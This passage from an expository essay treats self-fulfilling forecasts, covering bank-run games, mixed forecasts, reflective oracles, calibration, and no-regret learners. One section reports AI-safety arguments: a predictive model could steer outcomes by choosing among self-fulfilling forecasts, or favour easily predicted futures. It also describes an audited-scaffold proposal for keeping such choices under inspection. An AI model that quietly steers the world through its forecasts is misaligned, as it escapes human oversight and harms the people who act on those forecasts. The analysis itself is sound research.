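| --- | --- | --- |
| Stay | 110 | 0 |
| Withdraw | 100 | 60 |

The game has two equilibria in which each saver makes a definite choice. In one, both stay, and in the other, both withdraw. One equilibrium *payoff-dominates* another if it gives every player more. Both staying payoff-dominates both withdrawing because each saver gets 110 instead of 60.

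*Risk dominance* depends on what players would lose by departing from an equilibrium alone. A saver who withdraws while the other stays gets 100 instead of 110, a loss of 10. One who stays while the other withdraws gets 0 instead of 60, a loss of 60. In a game with two players and two choices each, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses. The products are 100 for staying and 3,600 for withdrawing, so both withdrawing is risk-dominant. Put another way, if a saver thinks the other is equally likely to stay or withdraw, staying is worth 55 to her and withdrawing is worth 80. She should stay only if she is at least 86% sure that the other will.

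Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority over risk dominance when the two conflict, although Harsanyi later preferred a theory based on risk dominance. If calm corresponds to the forecast of 0.1 and panic to 0.9, the newspaper would print 10% under payoff dominance and 90% under risk dominance.

Both tests require the savers' payoffs, which can't be inferred from the reaction function, and small changes in those payoffs can change the result. If insurance paid 55 to a saver who stayed while the other withdrew, her loss from staying alone would fall from 60 to 5, and both staying would be risk-dominant as well.

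Risk dominance also seems better suited to guessing what savers would do without a forecast than to choosing among forecasts. Staying is risky because neither saver knows what the other will do, and a trusted forecast reduces that uncertainty. If a saver takes a forecast of "10%" as the chance that the other will withdraw, she is 90% sure the other will stay, which is enough for her to stay too.

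Payoff dominance can't select an equilibrium when people disagree about which one is best. When Ann, Bea and Cal form a single group that needs two contributions, three accurate forecasts keep them safe, one for each pair of contributors. Each of them prefers the forecast in which the other two contribute.

### Drawing lots

In that case the predictor could choose one of the three forecasts at random and publish it, and the forecast would still come true. The predictor has to choose the odds. Equal odds would give each person the same chance of not having to pay, which is fair if the three people have equal claims.

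In a 1960s experiment that King and Mertens recount, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson told teachers that a test had identified certain pupils who would make remarkable intellectual gains. In fact, they had picked the names at random. Eight months later, those pupils had gained more in IQ than the others, although later reviewers warned against overstating the size of such effects. Random selection gave every pupil the same chance of a favourable forecast, but the researchers had to mislead the teachers about where the forecasts came from.

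Drawing lots makes less sense in the bank run, because all the savers prefer the 10% forecast. If the newspaper tosses a coin between 10% and 90%, the overall chance of a run is 50%. It has to print the number it draws, since the 50% average isn't self-consistent. Savers who hear about the coin toss the day before would have good reason to withdraw their money at once.

### Does choosing a forecast mean steering the world?

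Some AI researchers think a predictor shouldn't make this choice. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Predictive Models*, imagine a model that forecasts share prices for investors who trade on its answers. If it forecasts a fall, they sell and the price falls. A model that chooses between such forecasts is choosing what happens to the market, possibly for reasons nobody intended. Hubinger and colleagues point out that living people are harder to predict than dead ones, so the results could be very bad if the model favors whatever is easiest to predict.

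People may fulfil a forecast even if it looks bad to all of them. An investor who expects the price to fall does better by selling, just as a saver who expects a run does better by withdrawing. Hubinger and colleagues argue that if people did refuse to fulfil forecasts of disaster, the model would have an incentive to find predictable futures that merely look good.

If developers tell the model to choose the best outcome, they have to specify what counts as good, which they hoped to avoid by building a system that only predicts. Hubinger and colleagues say that rewarding forecasts for producing desirable outcomes would essentially mean building an agent, a system that acts to achieve goals. Rubi and Johannes raise the same objection.

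But a predictor that must print one of the three numbers selects an outcome even if it ignores the consequences. If a program prints the first self-consistent forecast it reaches, the result depends on where its search begins. The programmer may have chosen that starting point without considering the savers, but it still affects whether they lose their money. Góis and colleagues write that the designer's choice "exists even when ignored".

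People can end up with a self-fulfilling forecast without looking for one. Suppose a man often does what a program predicts. The forecasts make his habits more regular, later forecasts fit those habits more closely, and he may settle into a routine that neither he nor the programmer chose.

This reply is convincing for the bank run, where there are only three candidates and a person can compare them. It doesn't remove the worry about a model that writes detailed forecasts of the next ten years. Such a model might have an enormous number of self-consistent answers, and how it chooses matters more as that number grows. Searching them for the best score, or for the best result by some flawed measure of welfare, could lead to outcomes that nobody had considered.

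### A rule that outsiders can check

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes separating the prediction from the choice of what to publish. The predictor would learn to estimate probabilities from a fixed set of data, without ever being rewarded for the effects of its answers. Ordinary program code, called a scaffold, would then make the choice.

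The scaffold finds the self-consistent forecasts by querying the predictor for the probability of the event given each number that might be published. If there are several, the scaffold must choose among them using explicit criteria that people have audited. If there are none, it can choose a number that is close to self-consistent.

Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to choose the forecast with the lowest predicted probability of a harm that the designers have named. If the harm is a bank run, the scaffold chooses 10%. They also allow it to choose the forecast that most closely matches its own result, but all three match perfectly, so that criterion can't distinguish between them.

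The scaffold also withholds a forecast if publishing it would raise the log-odds of the harm, ln(p/(1 − p)), by more than a set limit compared with staying silent. Suppose the limit is 1 and the probability of harm without a forecast is 0.5. Printing 90% would raise the log-odds by about 2.2, so the scaffold would block it, while printing 10% would lower them. If the probability without a forecast were 0.02, even printing 10% would raise the log-odds by about 1.7, so the newspaper would print nothing.

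This answers part of the steering objection, because any preference for one outcome over another would be in code that people can inspect. It doesn't tell designers which preference to write. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that identifying the right harm is very difficult, and they leave it to the designers. Their check also assumes that giving no forecast is the cautious option. If a run were 95% likely with no forecast, the check would allow a forecast of 90%, because the forecast would make a run less likely. The proposal consists of requirements and proofs, and they have not tested it on a working system.

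Publishing the rule may also change how savers react. If they know that the newspaper always prints the calmest forecast that would come true, they may find "10%" less reassuring. The newspaper would then have to predict their reaction again, and there might no longer be a calm forecast that comes true.

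## Randomising a single forecast

In the bank rescue, no number the newspaper prints will come true, but the newspaper can draw its forecast at random from several candidates with stated odds. A forecast drawn this way is called a *mixed output*. With the right odds, the forecasts match the outcomes on average, even if every individual forecast is wrong.

### Why some mix always matches on average

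Suppose one candidate forecast would be too low if the newspaper printed it, and another would be too high. If the newspaper picks between them at random, the average error changes continuously from one sign to the other as the probability of printing the second forecast rises from 0 to 1, so at some probability it is zero. Jumps in R don't matter, because the two candidates stay fixed and only the probability of printing each one changes.

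The forecasts 0 and 1 can always serve as the two candidates, since no true probability is below 0 or above 1. If the newspaper prints 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, its average forecast is q and the event's overall probability is (1 − q)R(0) + qR(1). These are equal when

q = R(0) / (R(0) + 1 − R(1)).

If R(0) = 0 and R(1) = 1, both forecasts are correct and any value of q works. In the bank run, R(0) is 0.081 and R(1) is 0.946, so q is 0.6. A newspaper could forecast a 100% chance of a run 60% of the time and a 0% chance the other 40%. Its average forecast would be 60%, and a run would follow 60% of the time.

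That newspaper would be a poor guide for savers. Matching on average is the same as self-consistency for a single forecast, but it is a much weaker condition for a random mix of forecasts.

### An example with a small jump

Perdomo applies stricter tests to an example in which R(p) = p + 0.01 for forecasts up to 1/2 and R(p) = p − 0.01 for higher ones. Any fixed forecast is off by exactly one percentage point. If the forecaster instead announces 1/2 half the time and 1/2 + α the other half, for some small α, the average forecast is 1/2 + α/2. This equals the event's overall probability, (0.51 + 0.49 + α)/2.

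Each test assigns a weight c(p) to every forecast p. The forecaster passes if the errors, multiplied by these weights, average nearly zero. With a constant weight, the test checks only the overall average error, which Perdomo identifies as the standard that the economists of 1954 used. With a weight of 1 for forecasts below 0.2 and 0 for the rest, it checks only the low forecasts. If the weighted errors average exactly zero for every choice of weights, the forecaster is announcing the true probability each time.

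For the even mix, the weighted error is

(0.01/2) × (c(1/2) − c(1/2 + α)).

If c varies continuously, the two weights are almost equal when α is small, so the errors nearly cancel. If c jumps at 1/2, the weights can differ enough that the errors may not cancel. For example, in a test that counts only forecasts of exactly 1/2, the event follows 51% of them.

Perdomo proves the theorem by fixing a continuous test and then making α small enough for the mix to pass it, but words the theorem as if one mix could pass every continuous test. Once the forecaster has fixed α, a test with a steep enough continuous weight can still separate the two forecasts. A single mix can pass all the tests only if there is a limit on how steep their weights are.

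The expected squared penalty of this mix is about 1/4, roughly the worst possible in the example. A forecast of 0 gives the event a 1% chance, and a forecast of 1 gives it a 99% chance, so each has a penalty of 0.01. All these forecasts are off by one percentage point, but the penalties differ because the event is much less predictable under the mix. An even mix of 0 and 1 also matches on average and has a penalty of 0.01, so randomising does not itself make the penalty high.

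Perdomo concludes that a good predictor should steer outcomes as well as match them. As in the bank run, though, the penalty doesn't favour the outcome people want, since forecasts of 0 and 1 score equally well.

### Mixed outputs in the bank rescue

The jump in the bank rescue is much larger. Suppose the newspaper prints 0.50 with probability 0.505 and 0.51 otherwise. The bank fails whenever the newspaper prints 0.50 and survives whenever it prints 0.51, so it fails 50.5% of the time, which matches the average forecast of about 0.505. An even mix of 0 and 1 also matches the failure rate on average, but then the newspaper predicts the wrong outcome with certainty every time.

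| Output | Average forecast | Overall chance of failure | Error of each report | Expected squared penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 or 0.51, about evenly | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.50 or 0.51 | 0.255 |
| 0 or 1, evenly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |

The continuous tests distinguish the two mixes. If each error is weighted by the forecast itself, the weighted error has a magnitude of about 0.0025 for the mix of 0.50 and 0.51, and 0.5 for the mix of 0 and 1. But even in the better mix, neither report is close to the truth. Its penalty is slightly higher than that of always printing 0.50.

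Without a forecast, the bank is certain to fail, but randomising the forecast saves it about half the time. The savers might reasonably ask why the newspaper doesn't print 0.51 every day, since that forecast saves the bank.

### What one report tells its reader

The guarantee for a mixed output applies to the odds of the draw. Someone who knows those odds and the regulator's rule, but hasn't seen the newspaper, can correctly put the chance of failure at 50.5%. Once she reads "0.50", she knows the bank will fail. A reader who doesn't know the rule will take that number at face value and be off by 50 percentage points.

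This differs from tossing a coin to choose between forecasts of 10% and 90% in the bank run. There, either forecast becomes accurate once it is published, so the coin only determines which accurate forecast readers see.

The newspaper could try to protect its readers by sending the exact number to the regulator and printing "about 50%" for everyone else. The bank would fail after about half of these reports, so the public forecast would be calibrated. But the newspaper would be hiding the digit that determines whether the bank fails.

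Foster and Hart (2022), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give a reason why small differences between forecasts often don't matter. People who respond smoothly to forecasts do almost the same thing at 0.50 as at 0.51, so they lose little if the forecaster is calibrated only over groups of neighbouring forecasts. People who switch actions at a cutoff are often nearly indifferent between the actions when the forecast is close to it, so they could randomise there and lose little.

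If the regulator randomised its decision, the newspaper wouldn't have to randomise its forecast, because a single forecast near 1/2 would be self-consistent, as in the softened rescue. But a regulator whose cutoff is written into law may not be free to decide at random.

### Who sees the draw

So far the regulator has reacted to the number the newspaper drew, as usually happens when a predictor publishes its answer. Farina and Perdomo point out that pupils in the Wisconsin schools respond to the particular prediction made about them, not to the mix of models behind it.

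Randomising works much better if the regulator knows only the odds. Suppose the regulator again decides by running a copy of the newspaper's program the night before, but the copy draws its own random number. The copy produces 0.50 with probability 0.505, in which case the regulator stays out and the bank fails. The chance of failure is 50.5% whichever number the newspaper prints, so both numbers are correct to within half a percentage point. The newspaper can make the error as small as it likes by moving the two candidates closer together. The random draw plays the same role here as the coin in Death in Damascus.

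Hiding the draw doesn't always make a self-consistent forecast possible. If the regulator worked out the newspaper's average forecast from the odds and stepped in whenever it exceeded 1/2, the average would face the same cutoff as a single number, and no odds would be self-consistent. Randomising helps when the regulator reacts to the printed copy, because the chance that the copy prompts a rescue changes gradually with the odds.

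The benefit disappears if someone can foresee the draw. Ordinary computers generate apparently random numbers from a starting number called a seed, and two copies of a program with the same seed make the same draws. A regulator who has the newspaper's program and its seed can therefore work out what the newspaper will print.

| How the regulator decides | Chance of failure if the newspaper prints 0.50 | Chance of failure if it prints 0.51 |
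| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads the printed number | 100% | 0% |
| Runs a copy with its own random numbers | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| Runs a copy with the same seed | 100% | 0% |

Foster and Hart compare this to a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Choosing at random may be the best strategy in such a game, but not once the opponent knows which choice came up. In *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022), the opponent sees each forecast before acting, makes the event happen if the forecast is below 50%, and prevents it otherwise. The forecast is then always wrong by at least 50 percentage points, as in the bank rescue.

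### Oracles that answer at random

Computer scientists have studied a version of the problem in which the draw stays hidden. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) starts from programs that try to predict one another. If each runs the other to find out what it will do, neither finishes. A device that could predict every program would avoid this, but someone could then write a program that looks up its own predicted output and produces the opposite, like Ismael's box with the two lights.

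In this field, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that gives programs answers they may be unable to compute. A *reflective oracle* answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program M outputs 1 greater than p?", where M may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds. It makes a fresh draw each time, even for a repeated question.

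Consider a program that asks a reflective oracle whether the program's own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Let a be the probability that the oracle answers yes, so the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. If a were above 1/2, this probability would be below 1/2, so the oracle would always have to answer no and a would be 0, contradicting the assumption. If a were below 1/2, the oracle would always have to answer yes and a would be 1, again a contradiction. So a must be 1/2. The program then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the only case in which the oracle may answer at random. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) note in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that every reflective oracle must give this program even odds.

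The bank rescue has the same form if the regulator consults the oracle instead of the newspaper. The regulator asks whether the chance of failure is greater than 1/2 and rescues the bank if the answer is yes. The oracle answers yes half the time, so the chance of failure is exactly 1/2.

The newspaper can discover this by asking the oracle its own questions. The oracle will always say that the chance is greater than 0.4 and never that it is greater than 0.6. The newspaper can repeatedly halve the interval to find the number as precisely as it likes. It can then print 1/2 and be right, provided the regulator ignores the newspaper. The forecast is correct for anyone who doesn't know which answer the regulator got.

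### Why a reflective oracle must exist

On a graph of R for the bank rescue, the line drops from 1 to 0 just after the forecast passes 1/2, and it never touches the diagonal. Allowing any odds at the threshold adds a vertical line that joins the two levels and crosses the diagonal where the forecast and the true chance are both 1/2.

Kakutani's theorem, which Halpern used for randomised acts, generalises Brouwer's theorem. Brouwer's theorem requires a continuous rule that gives one value at each point. Kakutani's allows the rule to give a set of values at each point, as long as each set includes everything between its members and the rule's graph includes its own edges. The oracle's rules meet these conditions because they permit any odds at the threshold.

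Fallenstein and colleagues apply an infinite-dimensional version of the theorem to all programs at once. They start with a list that gives a probability for every oracle answer and every program's output. The oracle's rules and the steps of each program determine which revisions of this list are acceptable. The theorem guarantees that some list is an acceptable revision of itself, and that list describes a reflective oracle.

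There may be many such oracles. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program's probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, and this time outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. That probability can be 0, 1/2 or 1, depending on the oracle.

Fallenstein and colleagues find the same variety in games. Programs that use a reflective oracle to choose their best actions will play an equilibrium, and every equilibrium of the game corresponds to some reflective oracle. In the game with two savers, one oracle would lead both to leave their money in the bank, and another would lead both to withdraw it. Randomising at the threshold ensures that a consistent answer exists, but if there are several, someone still has to choose among them.

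### Later results

No computer can run a reflective oracle exactly, but a program can approximate one. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) proves that, for at least one reflective oracle, a program can produce a series of estimates that approach the oracle's odds for each question. Nobody can tell in general how close the latest estimate is.

The "grain of truth" problem, which Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993, concerns players who learn about each other during a long game. Each player starts with beliefs about the others' strategies and chooses the best response to those beliefs. The problem is to find a large class of strategies that includes these best responses, so that no player has ruled out what the others are doing. Wyeth and colleagues solve it with reflective oracles. Their class contains every computable strategy as well as the best responses. Wyeth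 and colleagues prove that such players end up close to an equilibrium when they repeat a known game forever. They also extend the approximation result to oracles for programs with more than two possible outputs.

Some programs run forever without producing an output, and a reflective oracle may assign the missing probability to any output. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with a different oracle, which answers questions about one predictor that averages over a class of programs. These programs can also consult the oracle, so the predictor forecasts a world that may contain users of its own forecasts. This approach requires all agents that use the oracle to start from the same beliefs, and they can plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

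The newest results concern *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised prediction method that uses every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to simpler ones. In the standard version, a program can approximate the predictor's forecasts but can't in general compute how close the approximation is, so the hypotheses can't freely use those forecasts. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) studies a version whose hypotheses can use the forecasts freely and therefore include worlds that respond to them.

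Kusum uses this to show that the predictor can learn a rule that covers only part of its data. Suppose every second digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s repeats the one before, while the other digits follow no computable pattern. One hypothesis uses the rule where it applies and copies the predictor's own forecasts everywhere else. However long the sequence, the predictor's total score can be worse than this hypothesis's by only a limited amount, so the predictor must learn the rule.

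The same reasoning applies to the bank rescue. Suppose the regulator handles banks one after another and asks the oracle each time whether the predictor's forecast of failure is greater than 1/2. This regulator is one of the predictor's hypotheses, so the predictor can make only finitely many large errors. Any forecast other than 1/2 would be off by at least 1/2, because the regulator would make the opposite outcome certain. With probability 1, the predictor therefore eventually forecasts exactly 1/2 every time, and the oracle's random answers determine which banks survive.

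## Repeated forecasts in a world that reacts

A newspaper that forecasts every morning whether a different bank will fail builds up a record. If banks keep failing more often than it predicted, it can raise its forecasts without knowing the reaction function. It can become calibrated even in the bank rescue example, where every forecast is badly wrong. Whether it does depends on the definition of "calibrated", and useless forecasts can satisfy the weakest definitions.

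### Why a deterministic rule can fail

In 1985 the statisticians David Oakes and Philip Dawid showed that no deterministic forecasting rule is calibrated against every sequence of outcomes. A deterministic rule always gives the same forecast after the same history. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) describes Dawid's construction, in which the event happens on a given day exactly when the rule's forecast for that day is below 1/2. The event then follows every forecast of 40% and no forecast of 70%. For every forecast the rule gives, the event's frequency on the days with that forecast is at least 50 percentage points away from it.

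This can happen even if nobody reacts to the forecasts. Each forecast depends only on earlier outcomes, so anyone who has the rule can work out in advance the sequence that makes it fail. If next year's weather happened to follow that sequence, the rule would fail just as badly. A regulator who runs a copy of the newspaper's program can produce the sequence on purpose without seeing the published forecasts.

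In the argument, 49.99% and 50.01% count as unrelated forecasts, each with its own record. *Approachability, Regret and Calibration; implications and equivalences* (2013) discusses the same construction and concludes that calibration is very sensitive to small changes in its definition.

### Randomising with a hidden draw

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that a forecaster who randomises can be calibrated in the long run, with high probability, whatever the outcomes are. An opponent who chooses the outcomes may know the forecaster's method, the whole history and the odds of each possible forecast today, but must choose today's outcome without knowing which forecast was drawn.

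Foster later published a simple procedure that randomises only between two very close forecasts. Such a procedure could work as follows. Suppose the newspaper prints whole percentages. For each one, it tracks the average error, which is the share of banks that failed after that forecast minus the forecast. Unused forecasts count as having zero error. If any forecast has an average error of zero, the newspaper prints it. Otherwise, since the error at 0% can't be negative and the error at 100% can't be positive, there must be two neighbouring forecasts of which the lower has been too low and the upper too high.

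Say the average error is +2 points at 50% and −1 point at 51%. The newspaper then prints 50% with probability 1/3 and 51% with probability 2/3. If the bank fails, the record at 50% gets worse if the newspaper printed 50%, and the record at 51% improves if it printed 51%. If the bank survives, the record at 50% improves and the record at 51% gets worse. These probabilities make the expected worsening and the expected improvement almost equal in both cases. Each new day also changes the averages less as the records grow, so the average errors shrink until only a small error remains, whose size depends on the spacing between the forecasts.

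This balance disappears if the regulator reads the newspaper first, because each forecast then worsens its own record.

### Grouping neighbouring forecasts

The newspaper doesn't need the hidden draw if its readers group nearly equal forecasts together when they check its accuracy. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* gives an example with 300 days. The forecast is 30.01% on 200 days, and it rains on 10 of them. On the other 100 days the forecast is 29.99%, and it rains on 80. Neither forecast matches how often it rained on the days it was given, but it rained on 90 of the 300 days overall, which is exactly 30%.

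*Smooth calibration* makes this grouping precise. To check the record at 30%, a judge gives each day a weight that falls gradually as its forecast gets further from 30%. For example, the weight could be 1 for a forecast of exactly 30% and fall linearly to 0 at some fixed distance. A forecaster is smoothly calibrated if the weighted errors are small for every set of weights that changes slowly enough as the forecast changes.

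Smooth calibration is easy against the opponent who makes the event happen exactly when the forecast is below 1/2. The forecaster says 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days, and the event happens on half of the days. The main theorem gives a deterministic procedure that achieves smooth calibration against every opponent, including one who sees each forecast before acting. The procedure uses only a fixed number of recent days and a finite list of possible forecasts. Foster and Hart later found a much simpler proof.

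If the reaction function R is continuous and doesn't change, the theorem implies that a smoothly calibrated forecaster must be close to a self-consistent forecast on most days. The outcomes that follow forecasts near p average about R(p), and calibration requires that average to be close to p. In the bank run, a newspaper that sets a small enough error tolerance will mostly print numbers near 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, even if it doesn't know the reaction function.

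### Forecasting by correcting past errors

Vovk and his colleagues introduced the K29 algorithm, which is simple enough to run by hand. It belongs to a family of methods called *defensive forecasting*. These methods make predictions by correcting past mistakes, whatever outcomes occur (Perdomo and Recht, 2025, *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*).

In Vovk and colleagues' setup, a sceptic bets against the forecaster. Each day the sceptic announces a stake S(p) for every possible forecast p. If the forecaster says p and the outcome is y (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), the sceptic wins S(p) × (y − p). As long as the stake varies continuously with p, the forecaster can always stop the sceptic from winning anything. If some forecast makes the stake zero, the forecaster gives that forecast. If the stake is positive for every p, the forecaster says 1, so y − p can't be positive and the sceptic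 can't gain. If the stake is negative for every p, the forecaster says 0 for the same reason.

K29 applies this defence to a sceptic who bets that past errors will recur. It needs a *kernel* k(p, q), a continuous function that usually measures how similar two forecasts are. Each day the forecaster does the following:

1. For each possible forecast p, add up all past errors, weighting each by its similarity to p. This gives S(p) = the sum of k(p, pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ) over all past days i.
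2. If S(1) is at least 0, forecast 1. Otherwise, if S(0) is at most 0, forecast 0.
3. If neither holds, S is positive at 0 and negative at 1. Find a p with S(p) = 0 by repeatedly halving the interval, and forecast that.

*Non-asymptotic calibration and resolution* studies a close variant and explains the intuition. The forecaster picks a number such that similar past forecasts were unbiased.

The simplest kernel is k = 1, which treats all forecasts as equally similar. S(p) is then just the total of all past errors, whatever p is. In the bank rescue it gives:

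| Day | Total past error | Forecast of failure | Outcome | New error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Rescued, survives | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | Not rescued, fails | +1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | Rescued, survives | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | Not rescued, fails | +1 |

The forecasts alternate 1, 0, 1, 0 forever. The total error never exceeds 1 in size, so the average forecast matches the failure rate about as closely as possible. Yet the newspaper makes a forecast with complete certainty every day and is always wrong. Vovk and colleagues find the same all-or-nothing forecasts whenever the sceptic's stake does not depend on the forecast, and remark that the forecaster "fulfils his task too well".

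The slightly richer kernel k(p, q) = 1 + pq does much better. It also requires the forecaster to keep the total error small when each error is weighted by its own forecast. The alternating newspaper fails this requirement, because each forecast of 1 adds −1 to the weighted total and each forecast of 0 adds nothing. On the bank rescue, K29 with the new kernel forecasts 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0.50, 0.86, 0.26, 0.60, 0.29, and the swings keep getting smaller. After a thousand days the forecasts are within about 0.03 of 1/2.

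A short calculation with the constant kernel shows why the method works whatever the outcomes. Let E be the total error so far and e the next error. The forecaster forecasts 1 when E is positive or zero, which makes e at most 0, and forecasts 0 when E is negative, which makes e at least 0. So Ee is never positive, and (E + e)² = E² + 2Ee + e² is at most E² + 1. After T days the total error is therefore at most √T, and the average error at most 1/√T. For m continuous tests at once, each with weights between −1 and 1, the same argument bounds the total weighted error on each test by √(mT).

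Continuity limits these guarantees. Vovk and colleagues run Dawid's construction against a version of their method that has tests concentrated around every possible forecast. The forecasts approach 1/2, but each one is wrong by about 1/2. Nobody who reads the forecasts with finite precision can detect this failure, because they can't distinguish the days with forecasts just below 1/2 from the days with forecasts just above it.

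K29 also works as an ordinary forecasting method when nothing reacts to it. Vovk and colleagues tried it on 1,000 random bits, then 1,000 zeros, then 1,000 ones. On the random bits, its forecasts nearly matched those of a standard rule based on the overall frequency of ones. They fell fairly quickly when the zeros began, and rose again when the ones began, but paused around 1/2.

### Turning a run of forecasts into one predictor

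K29 needs the outcome of each forecast before it makes the next one. A hospital or a school may want a predictor that works without this ongoing feedback. Perdomo shows how to get one from any online method with a guarantee like K29's. The developer runs the method for n rounds and keeps all n forecasting rules it used. For each new case, the finished predictor picks one of these rules uniformly at random and outputs that rule's forecast.

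Suppose the predictor has to pass m tests. With probability at least 1 − δ, its average weighted error on every one of them is at most

Regret(n)/n + 4√((ln m + ln(1/δ))/n).

Here, Regret(n) is the bound on the online method's total weighted error after n rounds. For K29, it is √(mn). With ten tests and 95% confidence, the error is at most about 0.12 after 10,000 rounds and about 0.012 after a million. This limit falls in proportion to 1/√n, and no method can improve on that rate in general, since even the error in estimating a coin's bias shrinks no faster.

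Perdomo's result holds however people react. The reaction function can jump, as it does in the bank rescue, and the regulator can read each forecast before acting. The random draw doesn't have to stay hidden, because K29's tests are continuous. The tests can also depend on facts about each case, such as a bank's size, so the predictor can be calibrated separately for large and small banks.

The proof assumes that people will keep reacting to a given forecast as they did during the n rounds, so that the average error over those rounds is a good estimate of the predictor's error on the next case. If the regulator raised the cutoff the following year, the newspaper would have to start learning again, whereas K29 itself would keep correcting its forecasts.

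The quality of the finished predictor depends on the tests behind it. Perdomo's method, starting from K29 with the constant kernel, produces a newspaper that tosses a fair coin between "certain to fail" and "certain to survive". With the richer kernel, it produces one that almost always prints a number near 1/2. Perdomo proves that a fairly small set of tests is enough to make a predictor performatively stable under the squared penalty. One test weights each error by p − 1/2, and for each rival model, another test weights each error by the rival's forecast minus 1/2. The coin-tossing newspaper fails the first test badly, with an average weighted error of −1/2.

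### Learners with little regret

Farina and Perdomo reach stability by a more general route, using regret. A learner's *regret* after T rounds is its total penalty minus the total penalty that the best single model would have received on the same outcomes. A learner is *no-regret* if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that its average regret shrinks towards zero. Many standard methods have this property, including gradient descent with suitable step sizes.

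They prove that if a developer runs any deterministic no-regret learner for T rounds and then picks one of its T models at random, with equal odds, the resulting mixture is performatively stable to within Regret/T. This means that, on the outcomes the mixture brings about, no single model would have had an average penalty more than Regret/T below the mixture's. The result holds however people react, because a no-regret guarantee covers even an opponent who sees each model before choosing the outcome, and a population that reacts to the model is a special case of such an opponent.

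Suppose the newspaper in the bank rescue prints the share of past banks that failed, starting with 0 on the first day. The first bank fails, so the newspaper prints 1 on the second day, and the second bank survives. The next forecasts are 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on. Banks fail after each forecast of 1/2 and survive after each higher one. After 100 days, the newspaper's average penalty is about 0.275. The best single forecast for the same outcomes would have been 1/2, with an average penalty of 0.25. The average regret is the difference, about 0.025. After 1,000 days, the average regret is about 0.003.

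If the newspaper looked only at the latest bank, its forecasts would alternate between 0 and 1, like those of the forecaster who fully corrects each error, and its average regret would stay at 0.75. Developers who retrain a model only on the newest data can fall into the same cycle. They avoid it if they instead train on all the data so far and then randomise over the models they have used.

The comparison holds the outcomes fixed, so a no-regret learner can still settle on a forecast that leads to bad outcomes. In the bank run example, if a newspaper's forecast is the share of past banks that had runs, a few early runs may be enough to make it settle at 0.9 instead of 0.1.

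Farina and Perdomo's result also holds for several forecasters whose predictions jointly shape the outcome, such as competing navigation apps or rival newspapers.

### Mixtures and single models

Farina and Perdomo allow mixtures because a single stable model may not exist, as in the bank rescue, or may be very hard to find. The difficulty depends on a number ρ, which measures how strongly people react to a change in the model relative to how sharply the penalty rises away from the best model. For a single probability under the squared penalty, ρ is the steepest slope of R, ignoring sign. It is about 1.25 in the bank run and infinite in the bank rescue.

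When ρ is below 1, repeated correction always leads to the one stable model. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that when ρ is even slightly above 1, finding an approximately stable model is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems in which a theorem guarantees that a solution exists but doesn't provide a quick way to find it. PPAD-hard problems, such as finding Nash equilibria in general games, are at least as hard as any in the class. Anagnostides and colleagues consider an efficient algorithm unlikely.

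The table shows how fast the error of a stable mixture shrinks over T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors.

| Setting | A single stable model | A stable mixture |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ρ below 1 | Error about 1/T | Error about 1/T |
| ρ clearly above 1 | PPAD-hard to find | Error about 1/T |
| Any reaction, squared or logarithmic penalty | May not exist | Error about 1/T |
| Any reaction, any convex penalty | May not exist | Error about 1/√T |

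The hardness result applies to models with many parameters. For a single probability and a continuous R, repeatedly halving the interval still finds a self-consistent forecast, however steep R is.

Running a learner for thousands of rounds can be impractical when every round requires releasing a new model. A large social media platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but be able to release a new model only a few dozen times a year. In September 2026 a second paper by the same two researchers, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, greatly reduced the number of releases needed. For a model with d parameters and a permitted error of ε, roughly d × log(1/ε) releases are enough. After each release, the developers learn in which direction the penalty falls and can rule out a large share of the remaining models. At the end they calculate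 the best probabilities for choosing randomly among the models they tried.

With one parameter, this amounts to repeatedly halving an interval. In the bank rescue, the newspaper first tries 1/2. The bank fails, so the newspaper tries 3/4. The bank survives, so the newspaper tries lower numbers, 5/8, then 9/16 and so on. On the tenth try it reaches 1/2 + 1/1024. An even mixture of that number and 1/2 is stable to within about 0.0005, which is closer than the other newspaper got in 1,000 days.

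According to the same paper, developers can replace the mixture with a single model if ρ is at most 1. They average the parameters of all the models in the mixture, weighted by the mixture's odds, and the average model is stable to within the same error. This requires a slightly stronger kind of stable mixture, which the paper's method produces. The result holds even at ρ = 1, where repeated correction can fail. For example, if R(p) = 1 − p, a forecaster who starts at 0.2 moves to 0.8, then back to 0.2, and keeps alternating. The average of a stable mixture is close to 1/2, which is the self-consistent forecast.

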